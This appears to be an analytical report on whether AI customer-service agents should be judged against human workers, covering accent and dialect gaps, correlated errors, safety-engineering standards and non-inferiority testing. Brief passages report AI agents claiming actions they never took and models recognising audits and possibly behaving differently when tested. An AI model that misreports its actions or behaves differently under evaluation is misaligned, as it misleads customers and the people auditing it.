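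Some researchers doubt that monoculture does much harm. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), using several algorithms gathers more information than using one, provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. If it is better, a company has to weigh its accuracy against the loss of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of hiring that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. The few people whom every employer rejects could still be seriously harmed.

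Customer service differs from hiring because a customer with a billing problem can't take it to a competitor. The closest parallel to applying for several jobs is needing service from several companies. If a bank, an insurer and a phone company all use the same voice model, and it mishears a caller's name, that caller could fail the identity check at all three. The hiring research makes this plausible, but it didn't track customers across companies.

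### Names, dialects and accents

Research on workers mostly measures whether they reply at all. *Racial Bias in Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2022) analysed more than 57,000 complaints to American airlines on Twitter. Black customers were 12 percent less likely to get a response than similar white customers, according to a summary by Pitt Business, the business school of one of the researchers. The study found no such gap for Asian or Hispanic customers, or when the profile picture did not reveal the customer's race. The researchers recommended hiding the pictures from staff.

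Two email experiments avoid the difficulty of finding truly similar customers. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 American public offices, such as libraries and sheriffs. Emails signed with a Black-sounding name were almost 4 percentage points less likely to get an answer, and the answers were less often cordial. According to Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*, Alexandra Feldberg and Tami Kim emailed about 6,000 hotels to ask for restaurant recommendations and found that staff replied more often to people with typically white names.

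Few of these employees did routinised service work. They could ignore an email, whereas a contact centre's software assigns the next caller to whoever is free. Feldberg and Kim recommended standardised scripts to reduce discrimination, according to NIOT Princeton's *Beyond Starbucks* (2018). They also advised employers to compare service quality across customers. Scripted workers may therefore discriminate less than these studies suggest, but the studies did not test them.

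An AI agent may understand some dialects less well than others. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) asked Rufus, Amazon's chatbot, shopping questions in several varieties of English. When they asked about a particular product in a sentence such as "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong 6 percent of the time. When they left out the verb, as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"), it was wrong 69 percent of the time, searching for other products instead of answering. The second figure comes from 36 questions, and software rather than real speakers produced the dialects, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

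Speech adds accents to the problem. In 2020, Stanford researchers found that speech recognition from five large companies got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) recalls. Current systems are much better but still uneven. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports how well two recent voice models answered spoken questions:

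| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The error rate nearly doubles between the first row and the last, a gap of about five points. The effect can grow when a call has many steps. On simulated shop tasks, Ray and colleagues found that accents reduced completion by 10 percentage points on average. The drop was 1 point for Google's system, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. The voices were synthetic and the systems are about a year old, so the exact figures may not hold for real callers today. But the differences between suppliers show that a company can reduce the problem by choosing its system carefully.

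Tests of names have had different results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. The test could detect bias, because it picked up artificial differences that the researchers had planted. But the models almost always recognised an open audit as an audit, so they may behave differently with ordinary requests.

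*FairFund-Bench* (2026) gives some reason to worry that a test that varies only the name may miss some unequal treatment. When it was obvious that the claimants for a sum of money differed only by race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When each claimant also had a different story, it did so in only 2 percent of cases. Different stories can justify different amounts, so most of that change need not be bias, and the average gaps between groups were fairly small.

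The studies of workers therefore mainly measure willingness to help, while those of AI agents mainly measure comprehension. Workers mishear accents too, but these studies did not test them on the same recordings as the AI agents. Until a study does, a company can't assume that replacing its phone staff with AI agents will make service either more or less equal.

### Finding and fixing mistakes

Customers don't reliably notice errors. In the electricity tests, the simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls (54 percent) had failed. The callers heard an assurance such as "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see whether the AI agent had recorded the right amount. People who call a human service worker can't see that either.

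An employer can check an AI agent for errors more thoroughly than a scripted worker, because the agent's software can log every message and action. A program can compare what the agent claimed with what it did in all of its contacts, while a supervisor typically hears a few calls per worker. However, checking the meaning of a conversation usually requires another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

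A shared cause makes an error easier to fix once somebody finds it. One improvement could eliminate most of Rufus's failures with the missing verb, while retraining a workforce, as the US tax authority did, can take months. But workers' shared errors can also be quick to fix, since rewriting a misleading script or database field helps a whole workforce, just as it helps an AI agent.

Changing an AI agent can also create new errors. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, many models did worse, so a company that rewrites a rule has to retest other requests. The correction also comes too late for customers who have already acted on the mistake, though a complete log would let the company find and contact them.

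### Established and assumed differences

Some differences are well supported. AI agents sometimes report actions that they never took. Researchers have documented this repeatedly in AI agents but have hardly looked for it in workers. Voice systems serve speakers with some accents worse than others, and the gap varies by supplier. Different language models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance, and buying from several developers removes only part of this overlap. An AI agent's actions are also easier to record and check in full than a worker's.

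No study described here shows that AI agents invent answers more often than workers do, resist impostors better or treat customers more equally, though these are common beliefs. Contrary to another common belief, workers who share a faulty script do not make independent errors. An AI agent's errors are likely to be more correlated than a workforce's, but the size of the difference is unknown, and the worked example shows how much depends on it. Quick correction is an advantage for a company that looks for errors, but one that waits for complaints may leave the same fault in place for months.

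## Is "as good as a human" a coherent standard?

Many companies would make a decision from two error profiles by asking only that the AI agent be as good as a human. Nobody can say whether an agent meets that standard until someone has specified which workers it is compared with, under which conditions, on which mix of requests, by which measure, and whether to count by answer, by call or by person seeking help.

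### Five choices

Each choice can tilt the result:

| Choice | Tends to favour the AI agent | Tends to favour the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Recruits with two weeks of classroom training, as on the Medicare line in 2004 | Experienced staff |
| Conditions | A scorecard that rewards speed | Time to look things up and colleagues to ask |
| Requests | General questions about published rules | Questions about a file that the AI agent cannot open |
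| Measure | Speed or cost | Customer ratings, as at Taobao |
| Unit | Person seeking help | Answer given |

The unit of measurement alone can change whether human workers or an AI agent score higher. Suppose workers answer 90 percent of questions correctly and the AI agent answers 85 percent correctly. If every call contains three questions and errors are independent, workers get the whole call right 73 percent of the time (0.9³) and the AI agent 61 percent (0.85³). But if only half of callers reach a worker, while the AI agent answers every call, 36 percent of all callers get a fully correct call from a worker, compared with 61 percent from the AI agent.

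People understand loose comparisons in everyday talk when they share the context. When a company says its AI agent is "as good as a human," it knows which staff and which calls it used for the comparison, but the customer doesn't, and the company gains if the customer imagines a patient expert. A claim that somebody could check needs more detail, such as "In May, on questions about lost parcels, our AI agent gave fully correct answers in at least as large a share of chats as our permanent staff did under their normal time targets."

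### Better at one thing, worse at another

Even that claim covers only one failure kind. Suppose a company compares 10,000 contacts of the same type on each side:

| Failure kind | Service workers | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 400 | 200 |
| Account opened to an impostor | 2 | 6 |

By a simple count, the AI agent is far ahead, with 206 failures to the workers' 402. But if one impostor does as much harm as w wrong answers, the totals are:

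Workers: 400 + 2w
AI agent: 200 + 6w

The two are equal when w is 50. A bank would surely choose a higher w, because an impostor might empty the account, and then the workers are better. A cinema whose accounts contain only old bookings might choose a lower w. Error rates can't determine w, because w is a judgement about harm.

The company is also a poor judge of how much each kind of failure should count, because it will tend to weigh failures by what they cost the company, and customers absorb most small losses themselves. AI agents and human workers can be ranked without weights only if one group does at least as well as the other on every kind of failure and better on at least one. No evidence so far shows this for either group.

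### How the baseline moves

Companies usually give an AI agent the easy requests first, which changes the work left for people. Suppose that easy requests make up 80 percent of the total, and that workers are 95 percent accurate on these and 60 percent accurate on the hard ones. Their average is:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

The AI agent then takes over the easy requests and gets 90 percent of them right. The workers, left with the hard ones, now average 60 percent. A report comparing 90 with 60 would make the AI agent look far better than people. It even beats the workers' old average of 88. Yet it does worse than they did on the same requests, and so does the service as a whole:

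0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%

In every 1,000 contacts, 160 customers now get a wrong answer, up from 120. The workers could offset this increase by using the time they gained to handle hard requests better, but their accuracy on those requests would have to rise from 60 to 80 percent. At Taobao, ratings for the requests left to workers did rise, but only slightly. If the company cuts staff instead, the workers may have no extra time.

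Staff cuts can create parity without any improvement in the AI agent. Suppose the AI agent is 82 percent accurate and the workers are 88 percent accurate on the same requests. The company then lets a third of the workers go, the rest hurry, and their accuracy falls to 80 percent, so the AI agent now passes. Managers can get a similar result by lowering the workers' target, as Canada's tax agency did for its waiting times.

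A baseline can also rise, for instance when workers get an AI assistant, so a claim of parity needs a date as well as a type of request. A company should compare the AI agent with its workers before the agent was introduced if it wants to know whether service has got worse, and with the best service its workers could now give if it is deciding what to buy next.

### Is parity enough?

People who would accept parity point out that waiting harms people too. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research organisation RAND, makes this argument for driverless cars. It draws on work by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, cars 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators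 keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then switch to them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Over the long term, early introduction saved more lives in every future Kalra and Groves examined.

The argument also applies to customers who are badly served now. About 25 million calls to the US Social Security line ended without service in one year. If the agency had an AI agent as good as its staff but held it back to improve it further, many of those callers would go without help during the delay.

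However, Kalra and Groves did not defend bare parity. Their cars start out 10 percent safer than the average driver, and they save so many lives partly because they improve quickly as they cover more miles. An AI agent can't improve in the same way from wrong answers that nobody notices. Kalra also thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (Kalra's spouse was then president of a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND says had no influence on the research.)

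Customer service also allows more options than deploying an AI agent now or later. An organisation with a jammed phone line can limit the AI agent to calls that nobody would otherwise answer. For those callers, the fair comparison is with no answer, so even a mediocre AI agent may help, as long as its mistakes don't leave them worse off than a busy signal would. Callers who would have reached a good worker within a minute lose very little by waiting a year for the AI agent.

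### Should AI do better than people?

Others want a stricter standard for AI than for people, for good reasons. A single fault in a shared model can reach thousands of customers. Customers seldom consent to being served by a machine, and a machine can't lose its job, feel ashamed or pay compensation. Some regulators already expect more of new technology. For example, most countries that have safety criteria for both old and new nuclear reactors set stricter criteria for the new ones.

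The worry about accountability has some experimental support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a loss of data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36 percent of them gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and had them divide the fault again. Among the judgements that had blamed the AI, 27 to 73 percent moved part of that blame to the victim or the user, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

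A customer who asks a company's chatbot for advice is both its user and its potential victim, so any blame shifted to the user or the victim falls on the customer. Under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim who bears any share of the fault cannot recover damages.

But a higher pass mark addresses these problems only indirectly. Companies can contain a fault that spreads by finding it early and limiting how many customers it can reach. They can address a lack of consent by offering a person, and courts can correct misplaced blame by holding the company liable, as they have begun to do. An AI agent could be twice as accurate as the staff and still leave a customer stuck in a chat with no way to reach a person. The three reasons also don't show how much better than people an AI agent should be, whether it should make 10 percent fewer mistakes or 90 percent fewer. There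 is a stronger case for a modest margin as insurance, since an AI agent that matches people in a test may be worse at something too rare for the test to detect.

### Do people judge machines more harshly?

Another common argument for a stricter standard is that the public forgives a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. RAND reports that people have little tolerance for machine errors. If customers react the same way, a company might need an AI agent to be better than its staff to keep customers' trust.

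The research is more mixed than that. Nguyen and colleagues cite two studies of driving with opposite results. Awad and colleagues found that when a person and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the system less than the person. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested.

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combined 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human staff. It expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no difference and a negative number means that customers responded better to people. The average was −0.13, a small gap. When the studies measured what customers did, such as buying something, the average difference was close to zero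 and could have been due to chance.

A bad outcome reduced the machines' disadvantage. For chatbots, it shifted the comparison by 0.19 in the machine's favour, more than their average gap of 0.12. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that customers take a refusal less personally when it comes from a machine that follows a standard procedure. This doesn't quite show that customers forgive errors, because a bad outcome could also be a correct loan refusal. About 70 percent of the studies used imagined scenarios, and the newest appeared in June 2023, before today's AI agents. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour, 2026), a newer meta-analysis by an overlapping team, reports that customers still tend to react more negatively to machines.

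*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which people held someone more responsible for a morally bad outcome if the teammate was an AI than if the teammate was another person. Similarly, a service worker who takes over a chat after an AI agent has misled the customer could get more blame than if a human colleague had misled them.

Customers' reactions matter to a company's sales and reputation, but they are a weak basis for a safety standard, because being told the wrong refund deadline costs a customer the same amount whether or not they forgive the mistake.

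### Matching people on each serious failure

A company could avoid much of the argument about weights by requiring the AI agent to do no worse than people on each kind of serious failure. In the earlier example, the AI agent would fail because it did worse than people at stopping impostors, however many wrong answers it prevented. This standard protects customers whose losses an average can hide, such as someone who has lost an account to a thief and gains nothing from other customers' better answers.

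French transport safety has a partial precedent. Under a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "at least as good overall", a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces or resembles. The current decree uses the wording "at least equivalent", so French officials now call the principle GAME. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state body that oversees the safety of metros and trams, lets a builder offset a weakness in one part of a system with a strength in another. But it does not let a builder offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as a derailment, with fewer individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian.

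A long list, however, is almost impossible to pass. If an AI agent is exactly as good as the workers at avoiding ten kinds of failure, chance alone will put it behind on about half of them in any one test. If the ten results are independent, its probability of coming out ahead on all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A good test allows for chance, but a strict rule would still reject an AI agent that stopped nearly every impostor and forgot slightly more disclosures than the staff did. Somebody therefore has to keep the list short, and deciding which failures are serious enough to include is a crude way of weighting them.

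Matching human performance is also a low standard for tasks that people do badly. At two American phone companies, impostors who failed every identity check still got control of the phone number in 9 of 20 attempts. An AI agent that let impostors succeed in 8 of 20 attempts would meet that standard.

### What the customer is owed

That example suggests a standard that doesn't depend on human performance. The company owes the customer the correct fare, the refund its policy promises or a true answer about a benefit, and it has failed if it doesn't provide this, however often its staff make the same mistake. Canadian taxpayers have a right to accurate answers from their tax agency, whoever or whatever gives them. When auditors asked Medicare workers about the $600 credit, they answered correctly in 14 of 70 calls. An AI agent that answered 20 correctly would beat the workers, but 50 callers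 would still not learn that they qualified for the money.

Nobody meets this standard every time. If regulators demanded perfection only from AI agents, customers would stay with workers who also make mistakes, and no worker could meet the same demand. What the customer is owed determines what counts as a failure, but not how many failures are tolerable. A sensible limit depends partly on what a well-run service can achieve, and good service workers are some of the best evidence of that. Some requests also have no single right answer. A customer who asks which phone plan would suit a family of five is owed reasonable advice, which is hard to define without considering what a competent person would recommend.

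### Three rules from safety engineering

Railway engineers had to compare new systems with old ones long before AI agents existed, and they don't accept every old system as a baseline. STRMTG requires a reference system that has run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident revealing a safety fault. A new system can't get permission to operate by matching one with an unsatisfactory safety record. The reference system must do a comparable job in comparable conditions, so a builder should compare a metro with a metro and a tram with a tram. Builders also have to account for improvements in good practice since the reference system opened.

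European railway rules make a similar assumption when they allow a comparison with existing systems as one way to show that a change is acceptably safe. *Is it safe enough* (van Veen, 2014) notes the premise "that the current situation is safe". The equivalent premise for phone lines, that the current service is good enough, is often false. A help line that answers 61 percent of test questions correctly would be a poor baseline.

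In the French system, the builder first follows any regulation or recognised technical standard that covers a hazard. Comparison with a reference system, even a good one, is the fallback. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the same order to driverless road transport. It also says that the reference for a driverless system should be another driverless system, although the references for some components may come from other kinds of transport. A company with no suitable reference can analyse each hazard in detail instead. By analogy, the best baseline for a new AI agent might be an older one that has done the same work well for two years.

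Both French guides also exclude a benefit that Kalra and Groves would probably have counted. A new tram line may save lives because people leave their cars at home, but the builder can't count those lives when showing that the tram is safe enough. STRMTG says that allowing this would lower the safety of future systems. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to ignore the benefit to callers who now get a busy signal. That seems too strict when a large share of callers get no answer, but it would be reasonable to report the benefit separately, so that it doesn't hide worse answers for everyone else.

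A second rule, common in British safety law, is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An English court explained the idea in 1949: an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a confirmation step would prevent $20,000 of customer losses a year. The company should add it if it costs $5,000, and may still have to if it costs $30,000, because that is more than the benefit but perhaps not grossly more. The calculation doesn't include human performance, so a company can't refuse a cheap safeguard on the grounds that its AI agent already performs better than its staff.

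*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that ALARP can be both too strict and too lax for new technology. The rule can require a company to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable. But if no practicable measure would make the technology safe enough, a company could do everything reasonable and still leave an unacceptable risk.

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by the German commission of that name, proposes a third rule. Governments should license automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the report also calls a "positive balance of risks", so merely matching human drivers is not enough. Once the balance is positive, risks that technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep the system off the road, but manufacturers must keep improving systems they have already sold.

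The same AI agent can pass one of the three rules and fail another. Suppose workers send 3 refunds in 1,000 to the wrong person, an AI agent sends 2, and a cheap confirmation step would reduce the agent's errors to 1.

| Rule | Verdict on the AI agent |
|---|---|
| At least as good overall (GAMAB) | Passes if the workers' 3 in 1,000 is itself a satisfactory record |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Fails until the company adds the confirmation step |
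| Positive balance of risks | Passes if the AI agent doesn't cause more harm in other ways |

### Why crashes are easier to compare than wrong answers

Even for cars, experts haven't agreed on which human driver to use as the baseline. Kalra and Groves used the average driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the positive balance of risks as a comparison with a human-driven, state-of-the-art car, which is a harder standard to beat. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN and EU rules both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rule ties the comparison to the conditions the automated system is designed for. Without that link, a car that drives only on motorways could get credit for being safer than people who also drive through crowded towns.

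Crashes still suit a human baseline much better than service errors do. A serious crash leaves damage that somebody notices, and usually a police or insurance record. Miles driven provide a common unit, and injuries can be ranked roughly from bruises to death. People also drive so much that their average record is well established. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. A wrong answer usually leaves no trace unless somebody checks it, and the harm depends on what the customer does next. Jake Moffatt lost money because he bought the tickets, but someone who read the same false statement about bereavement fares and stayed at home would not have.

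The most important difference is that a carmaker can't make other people drive worse to make its cars look better, but a company that runs both an AI agent and a contact centre can lower its own human baseline. It decides how many workers to employ, how to train them and how long they may spend on a call.

Crash statistics don't remove the need for judgement either. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that one criterion may limit deaths per year and another severe accidents per year, and that it is not straightforward to compare a system's remaining risk with such different limits. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) concludes that "safe enough" is an argument as well as a number. The two sides can rest at least part of that argument on a count they both accept when they judge a car, but they may disagree about what to count when they judge an AI customer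 service agent.

### Testing people and AI together

All these comparisons set machines against people, although the two often share the work. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should stop treating such comparisons as the main measure of progress and evaluate what people and AI achieve together. They worry that the comparisons steer developers towards replacing workers. They also cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, because its human partner finds its errors harder to predict.

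Kulveit and colleagues propose that developers keep testing AI alone as a quick first screen, then try the system with simulated human partners, and with real people before release. For programming, they suggest giving the same problems to people alone, AI alone and two kinds of team. A contact centre could likewise assign similar requests at random to workers alone, an AI agent alone, workers with AI suggestions, and an AI agent whose chats a worker can take over.

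Testing the whole service would catch failures that separate scores miss. At Taobao, handovers for technical problems left customers about as satisfied as usual, while handovers of frustrated customers went badly. An AI agent's own accuracy doesn't show which kind of handover it will cause. A whole-service test would also have exposed the problem in the moving-baseline example, because overall accuracy fell from 88 to 84 percent no matter who answered which request.

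Team testing still needs a human baseline, because somebody has to decide what the team should be better than, and the natural choice is the service before the AI agent arrived. Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned about jobs and wages, which customers may care about but which don't affect whether they get their refunds. And an AI agent that answers customers at three in the morning without human help needs to be safe on its own. Kulveit and colleagues accept this point for driverless cars, which they say absolutely need tests of their own.

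### When the standard is usable

Matching human workers is a reasonable standard for minor, countable failures on requests that workers already handle well. Calls about a taxpayer's own file nearly fit that description. In recordings from Canada's tax agency, workers accurately answered 93 percent of these questions on individual tax. An AI agent that matched them on the same type of call, with answers at least as complete, would provide good service. The agency would have to measure the workers' performance before handing over the calls, and keep using that baseline if it later cut staff.

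On general questions about individual tax, the same workers were right only 17 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the test. An AI agent that merely matched them would be as unreliable as a service that auditors had already found inadequate. The agency would need a minimum standard based on the service taxpayers are owed, and it should expect its workers to meet it too.

For serious failures, such as opening an account for an impostor, parity with humans should be one condition among several. The AI agent should do no worse than people on each type of failure, keep such failures below a fixed limit, and have every safeguard the company can reasonably afford. A company can't make up for missing any of these conditions with faster answers or a better average.

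People who can't get through at all are the exception. An AI agent can be worthwhile for them even if it is less accurate than the workers they never reach, as long as it meets the limits on serious failures and the organisation doesn't use it as a reason to answer fewer calls.

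## Measuring a baseline and setting limits on failure

To apply conditions like these, a company has to measure its service workers and its AI agent the same way and decide beforehand which results would be good enough.

### Running a fair comparison

The cleanest design is to assign each incoming contact at random, before anyone has answered it, to a service worker or the AI agent. Both then get the same mix of requests. They should also have the same policy documents, access to records and power to grant refunds. If only the workers can open a customer's account, the result will reflect that difference in access as well as the AI agent's performance.

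Each contact should then count for the side that first received it, even if the customer hangs up in the queue or the AI agent hands the contact over to a worker. Medical researchers similarly count patients who stop taking a drug in the group that was meant to take it. The alternative is to count only patients who followed the treatment, which here would mean counting only contacts that the AI agent finished alone. Schumi and Wittes (2011) write in *Through the looking glass* that American and European drug regulators want to see both results. A contact centre should also report both.

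Unanswered questions can make a chatbot less reliable than its accuracy rate suggests. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 90 percent of answers from GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, were accurate, up from 76 percent in the earliest test. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance. But the chatbot answered only 88 percent of the questions it was meant to cover, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If the 90 percent applies only to questions it answered, about 79 percent of the questions it was meant to cover got an accurate answer.

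The mix of requests also matters. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*, from a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, reports lower accuracy on tax questions, though from a much smaller sample. According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, a minister had told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The quoted remark doesn't specify which people the chatbot was compared with, or on which questions.

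Hard requests may be too rare to judge from a random sample. If they make up 5 percent of contacts, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 50. The company can test extra hard requests, report them separately and weight them at 5 percent in the overall average. To find realistic ones, it can ask the people who do the work. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) started from six uses of AI that financial specialists had described, including support for call-centre staff. A language model helped expand these into 107 detailed test scenarios, and people reviewed its work at each stage. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how similar two sets of scenarios have to be for a fair comparison.

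Graders should not know whether a person or the AI handled each contact. The company should remove names, signatures and reply times from chats, and have phone calls graded from transcripts, with a separate check for errors that don't show up in a transcript. The AI's writing style may still give it away, so the company should ask graders to guess which it was and publish how often they were right. Workers should not know which contacts will be graded either, or they may take more care than usual, as Canadian tax staff could when they recognised a colleague's voice on a test call.

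### What to publish about the workers

Researchers often don't report the conditions under which people took a test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a fuller standard for a very different subject. It covers what AI developers should report when they test whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. Most of what it asks about human baselines has a direct equivalent in customer service:

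| STREAM asks for | Equivalent in a contact centre |
|---|---|
| Number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them | Number of workers, their experience and training, and how the company chose them |
| Time allowed and time spent | The target for handling time and the actual length of contacts |
| Tools and other resources | The script, the software, any AI suggestions and help from colleagues |
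| How the testers motivated people | Pay, bonuses and the scorecard |
| Scores with a measure of uncertainty | The rate of each failure kind, with a confidence interval |
| Differences between the human test and the AI test | Requests, records or powers that only one side had |

Under the standard, a report should also state how far human graders agreed with each other. If a language model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone checked its grades against human grades. McCaslin and colleagues note that such graders can favour models from their own family.

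One part of the standard needs changing for customer service. A human baseline that is too low makes an AI look more dangerous than it is on a weapons test, where a high score is a warning sign, but it makes an AI customer service agent look safer than it is. McCaslin and colleagues advise testers to draw out people's best performance with enough time, good tools and rewards. A contact centre also needs to know how its staff perform on an ordinary day, so ideally it would measure one group under normal targets and another with time to look things up. The difference between the groups' results would show how many errors the company could prevent without an AI agent.

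Developers' own reports have noticeable gaps compared with the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three from spring 2025, and its recommendations included publishing more example test questions. A company comparing its AI agent with its staff could likewise publish a few graded contacts, with personal details removed, to show readers what it counts as an error.

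### Fewer errors, more harm

As the impostor example showed, even a fair comparison can mislead if it counts all errors equally. These invented results, for 100,000 contacts on each side, put a cost on each kind of error:

| | Service workers | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, costing the customer $10 each | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Grave errors, costing the customer $2,000 each | 10 | 60 |
| All errors | 8,010 | 3,060 |
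| Total harm | $100,000 | $150,000 |

The AI agent makes 62 percent fewer errors but does 50 percent more harm. The 50 extra grave errors add only 0.05 percentage points to its error rate, so a manager who looks at that rate will hardly notice them.

The ranking would reverse if a grave error cost less than $1,000.

A company that counts only its own costs could easily get the opposite result. Suppose a minor error costs the company $5, for the repeat call, and a grave one costs it $100 on average, because few customers get their money back. The workers' errors then cost the company $41,000 and the AI agent's cost it $21,000, so switching to the agent saves the company money even though its customers lose more.

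Customers should therefore have a say in the weights. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they decide how much worse a new treatment may be than an existing one. *Superiority and non-inferiority* suggests asking expert clinicians and patients for the smallest difference that matters to them. A bank could ask customers who have lost money, a consumer association and its own fraud specialists. They might consider one customer losing $2,000 worse than 200 customers losing $10 each, because the larger loss can mean missing the rent. Schumi and Wittes warn that such opinions may not satisfy a regulator who wants firmer evidence for the numbers.

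Publishing the number of failures of each kind leaves less need to agree on what each kind costs, because readers can substitute their own costs and quickly recalculate the total.

### Testing whether the AI agent is worse

For common errors, the company needs to show that the AI agent is not much worse than its workers. An ordinary statistical test for a difference may miss a real one if the sample is small. A non-inferiority test instead tests whether the AI agent is worse by more than an agreed margin. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) uses one to compare AI systems with top human performers at reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program works).

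The company first agrees on a margin, such as 2 percentage points, by which the AI agent's error rate may exceed the human agents' rate. After grading the contacts, it calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. The AI agent passes if the least favourable end of that interval is within the margin.

When both sides have the same true error rate p, the number of contacts needed on each side is roughly:

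n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an AI agent that is worse by the full margin to 2.5 percent (the one-sided 2.5 percent level). The 0.84 gives an equally good AI agent an 80 percent chance of passing (80 percent power). With an error rate of 10 percent and a margin of 2 points:

n = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 7.84 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,500

A looser test needs far fewer contacts. In *artbin*, a guide to software for planning medical trials, Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023) work through a case that needs 457 people a side, with 90 percent success on both sides, a margin of 5 points and a one-sided 5 percent significance level. Halving the 2-point margin to 1 point would raise the number of contacts to about 14,000 a side.

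Suppose the company grades 3,500 contacts on each side, and the workers get 350 wrong. If the AI agent gets 360 wrong, the interval runs from 1.1 points better than the workers to 1.7 points worse, and the agent passes. If it gets 380 wrong, the interval extends to 2.3 points worse, and the agent fails. This doesn't prove the AI agent is worse, because the interval also includes zero difference.

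With a very large sample, an AI agent can pass even though it is clearly worse than the human staff. For example, an interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points worse is within the 2-point margin but excludes zero difference. The company could then truthfully report that the agent is "not worse by more than 2 points", but not that it is "as good as our staff".

A wide margin makes the test almost meaningless. According to *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the typical margin was 8 percentage points among trials that compared percentages. If workers make errors in 10 percent of contacts, that margin would allow an AI agent to make them in nearly 18 percent. A fixed margin also allows a larger relative increase when workers make fewer errors. Two extra points mean a fifth more errors if workers get 10 percent wrong, but twice as many if they get 2 percent wrong. A company that is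 unsure of its workers' true error rate can therefore also limit the relative increase.

### How careless testing helps the AI agent

In most trials, sloppy work makes it harder for researchers to show what they hope to show. Schumi and Wittes point out that it tends to make non-inferiority tests easier to pass, because mistakes often make the two groups look more alike. They give the extreme example of a trial that accidentally gives half of each group the new treatment and the other half the old one. Such a trial would probably find the new treatment non-inferior, however bad that treatment was.

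Something similar happens when workers take over some of the AI agent's contacts. Suppose workers make errors in 10 percent of contacts and the AI agent in 14 percent, and workers take over half of the AI agent's contacts in time to prevent its mistakes. The measured error rate for the AI agent's contacts will then be about 12 percent. That is the right figure for the combined service, but it understates the error rate to expect on a night when nobody is available to step in.

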